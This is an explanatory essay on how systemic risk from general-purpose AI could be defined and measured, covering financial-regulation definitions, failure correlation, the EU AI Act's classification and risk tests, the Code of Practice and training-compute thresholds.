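# Measuring systemic risk from general-purpose AI: thresholds for harm, reach, cross-sector dependence and irreversibility

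## What is systemic risk, and what would a measurable definition have to do?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its parts. Economists developed the term for banking. Legislators, above all in the European Union, have since applied it to online platforms and to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. If a chatbot tells one patient to take the wrong dose of a drug and the patient falls ill, that is an ordinary harm, which doctors, courts and insurers know roughly how to handle. But if a thousand clinics rely on products built on the same model, the same fault misleads all of them, perhaps in the same week, and a patient who goes to another clinic for a second opinion gets the same wrong dose.

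Most people would call only the case of the thousand clinics systemic, but it is much harder to say which measurable fact makes it so. It could be the number of clinics, the number of patients, the sameness of the errors, the loss of the second opinion, or the time it takes to put things right. A company subject to a law on systemic risk needs an answer, and so does the regulator that enforces it.

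### What finance means by the term

Kaufman and Scott (2003) give one of the most cited definitions in *What Is Systemic Risk*: the risk that an entire system breaks down, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". They say the evidence for this risk is that most or all of the parts move together, as when banks fail in clusters. They also found that writers use the term for three different things. Some mean a big shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others mean a chain of defaults, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. A third group means failures that spread among banks with similar risks, even if they owe one another nothing. When one fails, depositors pull their money out of similar banks before they know whether they need to.

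The clinics are most like the banks with similar risks. But much of the damage in banking comes from frightened depositors, while the fault in the clinics comes with the product and can cause harm without anyone panicking.

How much systemic risk people find depends on which of these meanings they use. They find it most often, "almost tautologically" in Kaufman and Scott's words, when the term means any big, broad shock. There is little evidence that one bank's failure sets off a chain of others in American banking. When the Continental Illinois Bank failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits there or had lent to it. Congressional staff calculated that even a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made only twenty-seven of those banks insolvent. Counting connections would have badly overstated the danger, because most of the connected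 banks had enough capital to absorb the loss. Counting the clinics that use a model could also overstate the danger if most of them check its doses.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, defines systemic risk partly by its effect on capital. A shock, such as the failure of a market or a bank, sets off a chain of failures or significant losses, which makes capital more expensive or scarcer. He distinguishes this from *systematic* risk, the normal market swings that investors cannot diversify away, and warns against using "systemic" after the fact as a political label for any large financial failure. Article 2(c) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as any risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of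 the internal market. The article adds that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

None of these definitions contains a number. A writer in the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* thinks Kaufman and Scott's definition is probably the best so far but finds the word "breakdown" vague. The writer asks whether anyone could determine with precision that the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, had put the financial system at risk of breakdown. The economist John B. Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear operational definition would limit bailouts, because the government would have no rationale for a rescue when a failure did not meet the definition. By the same argument, a measurable definition of systemic risk from AI would restrain regulators as well as companies.

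EU financial law defines systemic risk broadly and requires the European Systemic Risk Board to help develop a "risk dashboard", a common set of quantitative and qualitative indicators. A dashboard suits a body that issues warnings and recommendations. But a law that places duties on only some companies needs a yes-or-no test to determine which ones. Supervisors also need one when they score large banks to decide which must hold extra capital.

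### Four dimensions and a disputed case

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, collected definitions from finance, complexity science, nuclear safety and other fields, and drew four dimensions from them:

- the scale and scope of the harm;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
- possible irreversibility;
- complexity, including interconnection, which lets failures spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

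The two medical cases differ in scale, from one patient to the patients of a thousand clinics. The larger case also involves collective harm, which a sum of individual harms doesn't fully capture. The sum includes every wrong dose, but it leaves out the loss of the second opinion, which patients lose only because the clinics err together. It also leaves out what happens if patients stop trusting clinics on matters where the clinics are right.

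Irreversibility alone doesn't make a harm systemic, since ordinary harms can be irreversible too. A single patient's death from a wrong dose is irreversible but not systemic. The criterion has to apply to changes in the system, such as clinics dismissing the pharmacists who used to check doses, or wrong diagnoses entering records that other doctors rely on. *Defining Systemic Risk* (Hendricks, 2009) offers a version of this criterion for finance, describing a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one that self-reinforcing feedback makes difficult to reverse.

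Complexity concerns the path that a failure takes. A bad answer to one patient may go no further, while a fault in many clinics can spread to pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. Failures can also happen at the same time without spreading from one institution to another. In ESRB (2025), the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers distinguish a chain, in which each institution drags down the next, from a hub with spokes, in which every institution depends on the same centre. They warn that a flaw in a shared AI model could make many institutions fail at once, and that traditional stress tests, which map what banks owe one another, capture this poorly. Hacker and colleagues account for this by treating the pervasive adoption of a single model as a source of systemic risk in its own right. However, they set no cut-off for any of the four dimensions, and when they apply the dimensions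 to test cases such as discrimination at scale, they rely on phrases like "substantial portions" of a group.

When many independent harms add up to a large total, a risk can be high on some dimensions of systemic risk and low on others. Suppose that each of 1,000 clinics has a 1 per cent chance of a serious dosing failure in a given year. If the clinics use unrelated tools and fail independently, about ten fail in an average year, and the chance of more than thirty failing in a year is less than one in a million. If all of them depend on one model and fail only when it fails, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail together in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none fail in the other years.

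Expected harm is therefore the same in both worlds, and only the spread around it differs. For *N* clinics, each with failure probability *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between failures at any two clinics, the variance of the number of failures is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. With no correlation, the standard deviation in the example is about 3 clinics. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, and complete dependence to about 99. When failures are independent, most clinics keep working in any one year and can take over patients and notice problems elsewhere.

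Dirk Helbing's narrow 2013 definition of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues reprint, requires failures that depend on one another, not just statistically independent ones. Others use the term more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review, drew its search terms partly from papers about large-scale harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies risks differently again, putting labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy under "systemic risks" and cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, however, includes cyberattacks and biological weapons among its systemic risks.

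The narrow reading seems better, because if a large total is enough, "systemic" means no more than "large". A casualty count would then be enough to measure it, and Schwarcz's complaint about political labels would apply. The broad reading does have a moral point, since ten thousand people whom a technology injures one by one are no better off for their injuries being uncorrelated. But a legislature can still regulate large independent harms under another name.

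The narrow reading still lacks a ready measure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research on what happens when many decision-makers share an algorithm, including a metric called outcome homogenization, which measures the extent to which separate systems exclude the same individuals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses philosophical doubts about this worry, including whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of such exclusion at all. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), any finding that models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst assumes independence looks like and which models and questions they compare. Models can also make the same errors because a question is difficult, just as clinics that share nothing would make matching errors on a disease that nearly every doctor misses.

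### Models, systems and proxies

The wrong dose may come from the model or from the product around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A fault in the parameters can pass to every product built on the model, whereas a fault in the instructions one company wrote for its chatbot reaches only that company's customers.

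Courts and regulators have already dealt with the distinction between models and systems. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material because components of the system had elicited the behaviour. Testing only the model will miss faults of this kind. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed embedded in the model. A remedy confined to one system can therefore leave a fault in place for every other product that uses the same model.

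Any measurable test starts from an *indicator*, an observable quantity treated as a sign of risk, and sets a *threshold*, the value at which a consequence follows. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the indicator is the average number of monthly active recipients in the Union and the threshold is 45 million. Platforms at or above that number must assess and reduce systemic risks. An indicator is usually a *proxy* for something that nobody can measure directly.

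A proxy can become less reliable as conditions change. Schwarcz treats a chain of bank failures as a proxy for damage to the supply of capital. This proxy worked well while companies depended on banks for funding, but it became less informative as they turned to the capital markets.

### Three jobs for a test

Laws on AI use thresholds for three purposes. A *classification test* decides which models or developers the law regulates. A *risk test* decides which possible harms of a regulated model count as systemic, so that its developer must assess and reduce them. An *incident test* decides whether something that has happened is serious enough to report.

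A number that works well for one purpose can be useless for another. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is available before anyone uses the model, so it suits classification. It doesn't help in deciding whether wrong doses or forged election notices deserve more of the developer's attention, or whether last week's failure at the clinics was serious. Deaths are an obvious measure for an incident test, but an unreleased model has caused none, so a classification test based on deaths would come too late. User numbers can be used to classify a model already on the market, but an incident test needs the number of people the fault affected, which may be a small fraction of all users.

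Hacker and colleagues criticize the EU AI Act for conflating two of these tasks, because its definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They argue that less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. A legislature may still decide to regulate only some developers in order to spare small companies, draw a clear line or concentrate enforcement where the risk is most likely. However, these policy reasons do not show that the models left unregulated are safe.

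### Standards for judging a test

*Validity* comes first, because a precise measure of the wrong thing is still a bad test. The indicator has to rise and fall with systemic risk, and the Continental Illinois figures show how poorly a plausible indicator can track it. Some scholars doubt that full validity is possible. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to make those models converge. If they are right, measurement alone cannot determine which model to use, so a legislature has to choose one and defend its choice.

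The information must also be *available before harm occurs*, at least for classification and risk tests. Experience in banking suggests this may be hard. Kaufman and Scott write that solvent and insolvent banks are fairly easy to tell apart after a crisis, but that before one the information is often missing, late or unreliable.

Part of the reason is that banks report their own capital ratios, which is why *verifiability by outsiders* and *resistance to gaming* matter. Banks close to insolvency tend to set aside too little for bad loans and to inflate their reported ratios, sometimes by fraud. An AI developer whose duties begin at a certain number has a similar motive to report a lower one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore lists verifiability as an advantage of using compute, since outside parties could ideally check it without seeing trade secrets, with help from the companies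 that supply the computing power.

*Cost* covers both the expense of measuring and who bears the resulting duties. The same paper values compute because it tracks spending. It estimates that training with 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and with 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups. These figures exclude staff and any computing after the initial training phase.

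Finally, a test needs *stability as technology changes*, which can conflict with validity. A fixed number may become outdated as developers get more capability out of the same resources. A relative standard such as "the most advanced models" adjusts as technology improves, but it creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target problem. A model can lose its systemic classification because a rival released something better, even though the clinics still use it exactly as before.

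## What does EU law require before a risk counts as systemic?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a relative standard with a fixed number. It places extra duties on some *providers*, the companies that develop a general-purpose model or market it under their own name. Article 51 sets the test for classifying a model as having systemic risk. Article 3 defines the systemic risks that providers of those models must assess and reduce. It is unclear how the two articles fit together, and the answer affects whether a fault like the clinics' wrong doses counts as systemic.

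The definition of systemic risk is in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the Act. To count as systemic, a risk must:

- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, whether they have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable", on society as a whole or on public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights;
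- be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the companies that build products on the model.

None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold. Point 2 of the same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a harmless model poses no systemic risk, even if it has 100 million users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

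### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read "specific". On the strictest reading, a risk counts only if weaker models pose no risk of that category. Almost no risks would qualify, since older models can already assist with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest reading, the most advanced models must have the capability that creates the risk, but weaker models may have it too. The ability to write text would be enough, so the definition could cover large-scale discrimination and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

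Hacker and colleagues settle on the reading that a risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. This fits the Act's definition of risk. It also fits recital 110, an introductory paragraph that helps lawyers interpret the Act, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open test, but they think the law as written doesn't allow one.

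Researchers could test for such a difference by giving three groups of volunteers the same task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and letting one group use a frontier model, another an older model and the last no model. But the law doesn't specify how large the difference must be, or which older model to compare with. Suppose that a novice has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at a dangerous task without AI, and that each new generation of models adds one percentage point. No model seems much more dangerous than its predecessor, but by the fourth generation the chance is 5 per cent, five times what it was without AI.

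Under this comparison, if an older model would give the thousand clinics the same wrong doses, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, however many patients it harms. Hacker and colleagues accept that this follows from the text, and it is one of their reasons for wanting to change the text. If better models make fewer dosing errors, the condition is even harder to meet. Someone could reply that clinics dismiss their pharmacists only once a model seems good enough to replace them, so the danger grows with capability. Proving that would take evidence about staffing at the clinics as well as tests of the model.

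### "Significant impact on the Union market"

The two parts of this condition require different evidence. A regulator could measure reach by counting users, business customers or products. It could use incident reports to prove actual negative effects, but would need safety tests, experiments and expert judgement to assess foreseeable ones. The Act doesn't say how large an impact must be to be significant.

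Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, shows why the definition needs to cover foreseeable effects as well as reach. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners, partly to reduce the risk of cybercrime. Some people claimed that even users without security training could use the model to find software vulnerabilities and build working attacks. The model has little reach with so few users, but its foreseeable effects on public security could be serious, especially if someone steals it or Anthropic widens access.

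The meaning of "Union market" is also unclear. Read narrowly, the term refers to commercial interests, which would suit the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise internal market rules. But large-scale discrimination may violate the rights of millions of people while affecting trade only indirectly. Hacker and colleagues therefore prefer to read the market as something that law constitutes, with fundamental rights as part of it. They admit that the wording isn't conclusive, because the definition still seems to require a market impact in addition to the negative effects. They also point out that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but doesn't require a market impact.

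What a company has to measure depends on which reading applies. Under the commercial reading, it would measure lost sales, interrupted services or higher costs. Under the broader reading, it could count the job applicants whom employers wrongly rejected because their recruitment software used the same model.

### "At scale across the value chain"

Hacker and colleagues describe this as vertical spread, from a model into the services that companies build on it. Platform law deals more with horizontal spread, from one user to another. The clinics are a clear case of vertical spread. An investigator could prove it by listing the products that use the model, entering questions known to produce a wrong dose, and counting how many products repeat the error. Some products would catch the error because their makers added checks. The condition requires only that the risk *can* spread, so it can be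 met before any harm occurs, but the law again sets no number for "at scale".

Cyberattacks fit this condition less easily. If one person uses a model to write a destructive program, the damage spreads through computer networks whose owners may never have used the model, rather than along the model's value chain. But the definition's phrase about spreading can describe either the negative effects or the risk itself. If it describes the risk, a dangerous capability that passes into many products may meet the condition, even when the damage spreads another way.

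### Which capabilities are "high-impact"?

Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. To apply this, someone has to decide how many models count as the most advanced, which capabilities to compare, and how close a score must be to count as a match. Suppose the three best models score 90, 84 and 70 on a test. A new model must score 90 if only the best one counts as most advanced, but 70 is enough if all three do. The definition also leaves open whether a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models in programming but is far behind them in biology.

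The standard moves with every better model. Hacker and colleagues point out that it also becomes vague when progress stalls, because many models then have similar capabilities near the top. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition recursive because it defines high capability by reference to whatever is currently high. The definition could still be usable if a regulator published a list of reference models, a set of tests and a permitted margin, and updated all three on fixed dates. Without these, two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree about whether it meets the definition.

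### Two routes into the regulated class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as consolidated at 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as posing systemic risk. One is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

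The other is *designation*, an individual decision by the Commission. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models on the first route, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As Carey describes them, and as recital 111 partly repeats them, the criteria are:

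- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text;
- training compute, or related quantities such as the cost, duration and energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, speech or images;
- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability, its ability to take on new tasks without further training, and the tools it can use;
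- its reach in the internal market, for which the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Companies can count several of these things, but the counts alone don't establish whether a risk is systemic. Carey points out that it is unclear whether the Commission must consider every criterion or may select among them, and that the annex gives no weights. A small model with many business users would score low on parameters and high on reach, with no rule for deciding which matters more. No criterion directly measures whether users' failures would coincide, whether different sectors depend on the same model, or whether the damage could be undone. The Commission could take the number of clinics into account directly, but the loss of the second opinion only under "impact".

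Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to update the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission must use *delegated acts*, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law. The paragraph refers to "thresholds" for both routes to classification, although only the presumption has a number. In questions and answers published before its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it might adjust the compute figure or add further thresholds so that the test would still single out the most advanced models. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by October 2026.

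The compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, but the legal definition shifts as the most advanced models improve. A model above the threshold is therefore still presumed to match the most advanced models even after they have overtaken it. If the Commission raises the threshold to correct this, some widely used older models will lose the presumption.

### Must a model be at the frontier, and is that enough?

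Read literally, Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. A model "shall be classified" this way if it meets either of two conditions, and the first concerns only capabilities. Recital 111 supports this reading because it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risks, without a separate finding of risk.

Hacker and colleagues argue instead that frontier capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the law would cover a highly capable model even if near-perfect safeguards prevented it from causing systemic harm. The Act gives this reading some support. Carey notes that a provider whose model meets the threshold may argue that the model's "specific characteristics" should keep it out of the class. That right would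 have little purpose if capability always determined classification.

But the same right also suggests that capability is enough by default, since the provider has to argue for an exception. Letting good safeguards take a model out of the class would also create a practical problem, because the provider would lose the legal duties that help keep those safeguards working. A later change to the product could then weaken them, and the provider would have no duty to assess the result. The more natural reading is that frontier capability brings a model into the class unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

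It is less clear whether a model must have frontier capabilities to count as posing systemic risk. Under recital 111, a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. Article 51 also allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of frontier models. Under this wording, the Commission could designate an older model because much of the health sector relies on it.

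After designation, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, but Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the older model has no such capabilities, its provider could argue that there are no systemic risks to assess, which would leave it with almost nothing to do under the risk test despite the designation.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make this conflict harder to avoid. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models and exclude generic abilities such as producing text or images. A regulator therefore can't easily resolve the conflict by calling the older model's ordinary text generation a high-impact capability. This narrows what counts as a high-impact capability, but it doesn't show that having one is enough for classification.

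A court might hold that designating a model for equivalent impact treats it as if it had high-impact capabilities. This would give the words "or an impact" a purpose, but it would stretch the wording of Article 3(65), and a recital can't override an article. Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act instead. They would define systemic risk as any sufficiently serious risk that can spread at scale, from any model. A separate provision would say which providers have duties, using criteria such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. The wrong doses could then count as a systemic risk even if the legislature exempted the company behind the model.

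### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers a more detailed method than the definition in Article 3(65). Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as Hacker and colleagues describe it, starts from five types of risk, which match the five kinds of negative effect in Article 3(65). It then sets out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the article's three conditions and add no numbers.

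Appendix 1 also lists six contributing characteristics, which strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic but are not required. A company could find something to measure for each.

| Contributing characteristic | Possible measure | What a company would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Rise in risk from weaker to stronger models | Which models to compare, and how steep a rise matters |
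| Reach-dependent | Rise in risk as users or business customers increase | Which users or customers to count |
| High velocity | Time from the first failure to serious harm | How fast is too fast |
| Compounding effects | Further failures that follow from the first | How to show that the first failure caused the others |
| Difficulty of reversal | Time and cost of restoring the earlier state | Which earlier state, and what cost is too high |
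| Asymmetric impact | Amount of harm relative to the number of people or events behind it | What ratio is out of proportion |

None of the six can be measured as written, because the Code gives no unit or cut-off for them. Velocity and difficulty of reversal come closest, since a company can record time in hours or months. But Carey describes velocity in the Code's later drafts as escalation too fast to mitigate, so whether a risk meets that description would depend on who has to respond. An error that spreads in two days may be too fast for a small clinic but manageable for a national health service.

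Reach-dependence can't separate systemic from ordinary risk at all, since the expected harm from unrelated mistakes also grows with the number of users.

If "specific to high-impact capabilities" means that the risk is significantly higher in more capable models, as Hacker and colleagues believe, then capability-dependence, a contributing characteristic, largely repeats an essential one, and a provider that counts both would be counting much the same evidence twice. The drafters may have understood "specific" differently, or they may have tolerated some overlap.

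The most definite part of Appendix 1 is its list of four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

For these four risks, the drafters have in effect applied the characteristics on behalf of every provider. A company that follows the Code must examine the risk of cyber offence without first proving that it can be systemic. This spares companies much of the argument over definitions, but it leaves open how serious a particular danger is, since cyber offence ranges from one stolen password to the failure of a power grid, and manipulation from one deceived customer to a distorted election.

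In a separate process, providers consider all five types of risk and identify further systemic risks themselves. They would have to identify wrong doses at a thousand clinics this way, as a risk to public health. The provider would then face every difficulty in applying the definition, especially in judging whether an older model would make the same mistakes. Hacker and colleagues fear that discrimination and hallucinations will receive little attention for similar reasons. They report that the negotiators disagreed over whether to focus on extreme risks or to give fundamental rights equal weight, which would have made the costs to providers harder to calculate. The final list covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

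### Who decides what counts?

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks these gaps follow from how the Act uses the idea of systemic risk. He argues that lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause, so they turned their uncertainty into a legal category. The compute threshold and the comparison with the most advanced models refer to past models, and companies cannot tell from either which harms the law is meant to prevent. A model below the threshold could be dangerous if a power company built it into its control systems, while one above it might pose no systemic risk.

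Carey compares this with the EU's rules on fishing nets. Regulators set mesh sizes that let small fish escape, because scientists believed this would protect the stock. Some experts later questioned the idea, since catching the largest fish leaves fewer of them to pass on the genes for size. The law had adopted a scientific view that later changed, and Carey expects the same difficulty with AI, where the science is already less settled.

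His second complaint is about who fills the gaps. The companies that build the models have most of the technical expertise, helped draft the Code alongside academics and civil society groups, and carry out the risk assessments. He predicts that they will favour risks they can quantify and model. As evidence he cites the Code's third draft, which placed fundamental rights among other risks for potential consideration. The final text does much the same, but this doesn't prove that companies caused it. The mandatory list includes biological weapons and loss of control, which are not among the easiest risks to quantify.

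Defenders of the Act answer that a flexible standard can follow a changing technology. In October 2026, Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had defended the Act's ability to keep up. She said that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Act's history also favours flexibility. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and Carey himself says that their commitment to fixed risk categories made it harder for them to respond. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, he describes a dilemma in which detailed rules can't adapt to surprises but vague ones leave companies unable to plan. He doesn't argue that general-purpose AI should go unregulated.

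One of his criticisms goes too far. He writes that no one can determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities until it is on the market or developers have used it. Recital 111 states only that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer at that stage. Companies can test many capabilities before release, and the compute presumption doesn't depend on release. Providers also don't make the final decision about risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

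The flexibility that Virkkunen defends works better for the classification test than for the risk test. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and revise the criteria in Annex XIII. But the European Union's 2026 amendments don't include Article 3 in the list of articles under which it may adopt such acts, so it can't use one to put a number on that article's terms "significant impact" or "at scale". It can explain those terms in guidelines or challenge a provider's assessment. Otherwise, providers have to choose the cut-offs themselves, as Carey feared.

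## Do training compute and benchmark scores pick out the right models?

The EU AI Act's classification test has one firm number, the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Capability is harder to quantify. The Act also allows for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, and outside experts working for the European Commission's research service have proposed combining several benchmark scores into a second yes-or-no test. The two tests give opposite results for some models.

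### Why the law counts operations

Language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers describe it with *scaling laws*. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on this pattern. Better prediction goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and rely on it for more important work. Each step from compute to risk is imprecise. On some tasks, for instance, models got worse as they grew, and only much larger ones recovered. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

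They still prefer compute to the alternatives, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, early enough for a regulator to require protection against theft of the model. Benchmark scores are available only after training. Compute is also harder to manipulate, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model less useful.

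Heim and Koessler want to use the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the provider needs. They compare this with the approach of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a fuller risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its provider has to do some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official attention unless the Commission designates it.

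### How to calculate training compute

For today's language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of training tokens. For every token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

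Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote, is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent.

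A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they actually reached, usually between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders can check this kind of estimate more easily because it doesn't require knowing the model's design or the size of its training data, which companies often keep secret.

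In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.1 × 10²⁵, the mean is about 9.4 × 10²⁴ and the model stays just below the threshold. Few models are that close, so a factor of 1.4 will seldom change the result. Disagreement about which operations to count can change it more often.

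### What does "cumulative" include?

The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which under recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. *Pre-training* is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the model afterwards with a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Synthetic data* is training material that AI models have produced.

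Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe that phase and fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 per cent to the total. Erben and colleagues would count every operation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material tailored to the model's current state. They would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, which they compare to an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge, however, that the recital lists it. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 per cent of the compute.

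Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 2.5 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on generating reusable synthetic data. Heim and Koessler's method gives a total of 7 × 10²⁴ and the Joint Research Centre study's method gives 9.5 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold. Only the recital's method, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, puts the model above it.

Counting pre-training alone made more sense in 2024 than it does now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 to later phases, and they say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. The recital's broader count includes later phases but is hard to audit. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines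 under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, adds that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Industry has an interest in a lower count, but the objection is sound, and Erben and colleagues describe much the same problem. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps only the best, it is unclear whether to count the compute for one answer or for all hundred.

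### More capability from the same compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine techniques that improve a model without adding much to its official compute count. One is extensive fine-tuning of a model that starts below the threshold. Another is *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a more capable one and so needs less training. Developers can also let a model reason for longer when it answers a question, which uses compute after training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the compute that such techniques save to a model's total. This would make the count more accurate but much more complicated, and they concede that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

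Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that added about 2 per cent to its compute. Small models like this one still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects, so a gain on one test doesn't make them as capable in general.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would perform like an unimproved model trained with twice the threshold. They reply that developers can improve their largest models in the same way, so the ranking of models should change less than their absolute abilities. That is a good defence if the law is meant to identify the most advanced models,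 as Article 51 is, but a poor one if it is meant to catch every model that can help someone build a weapon, because a model can provide that help even when better models exist.

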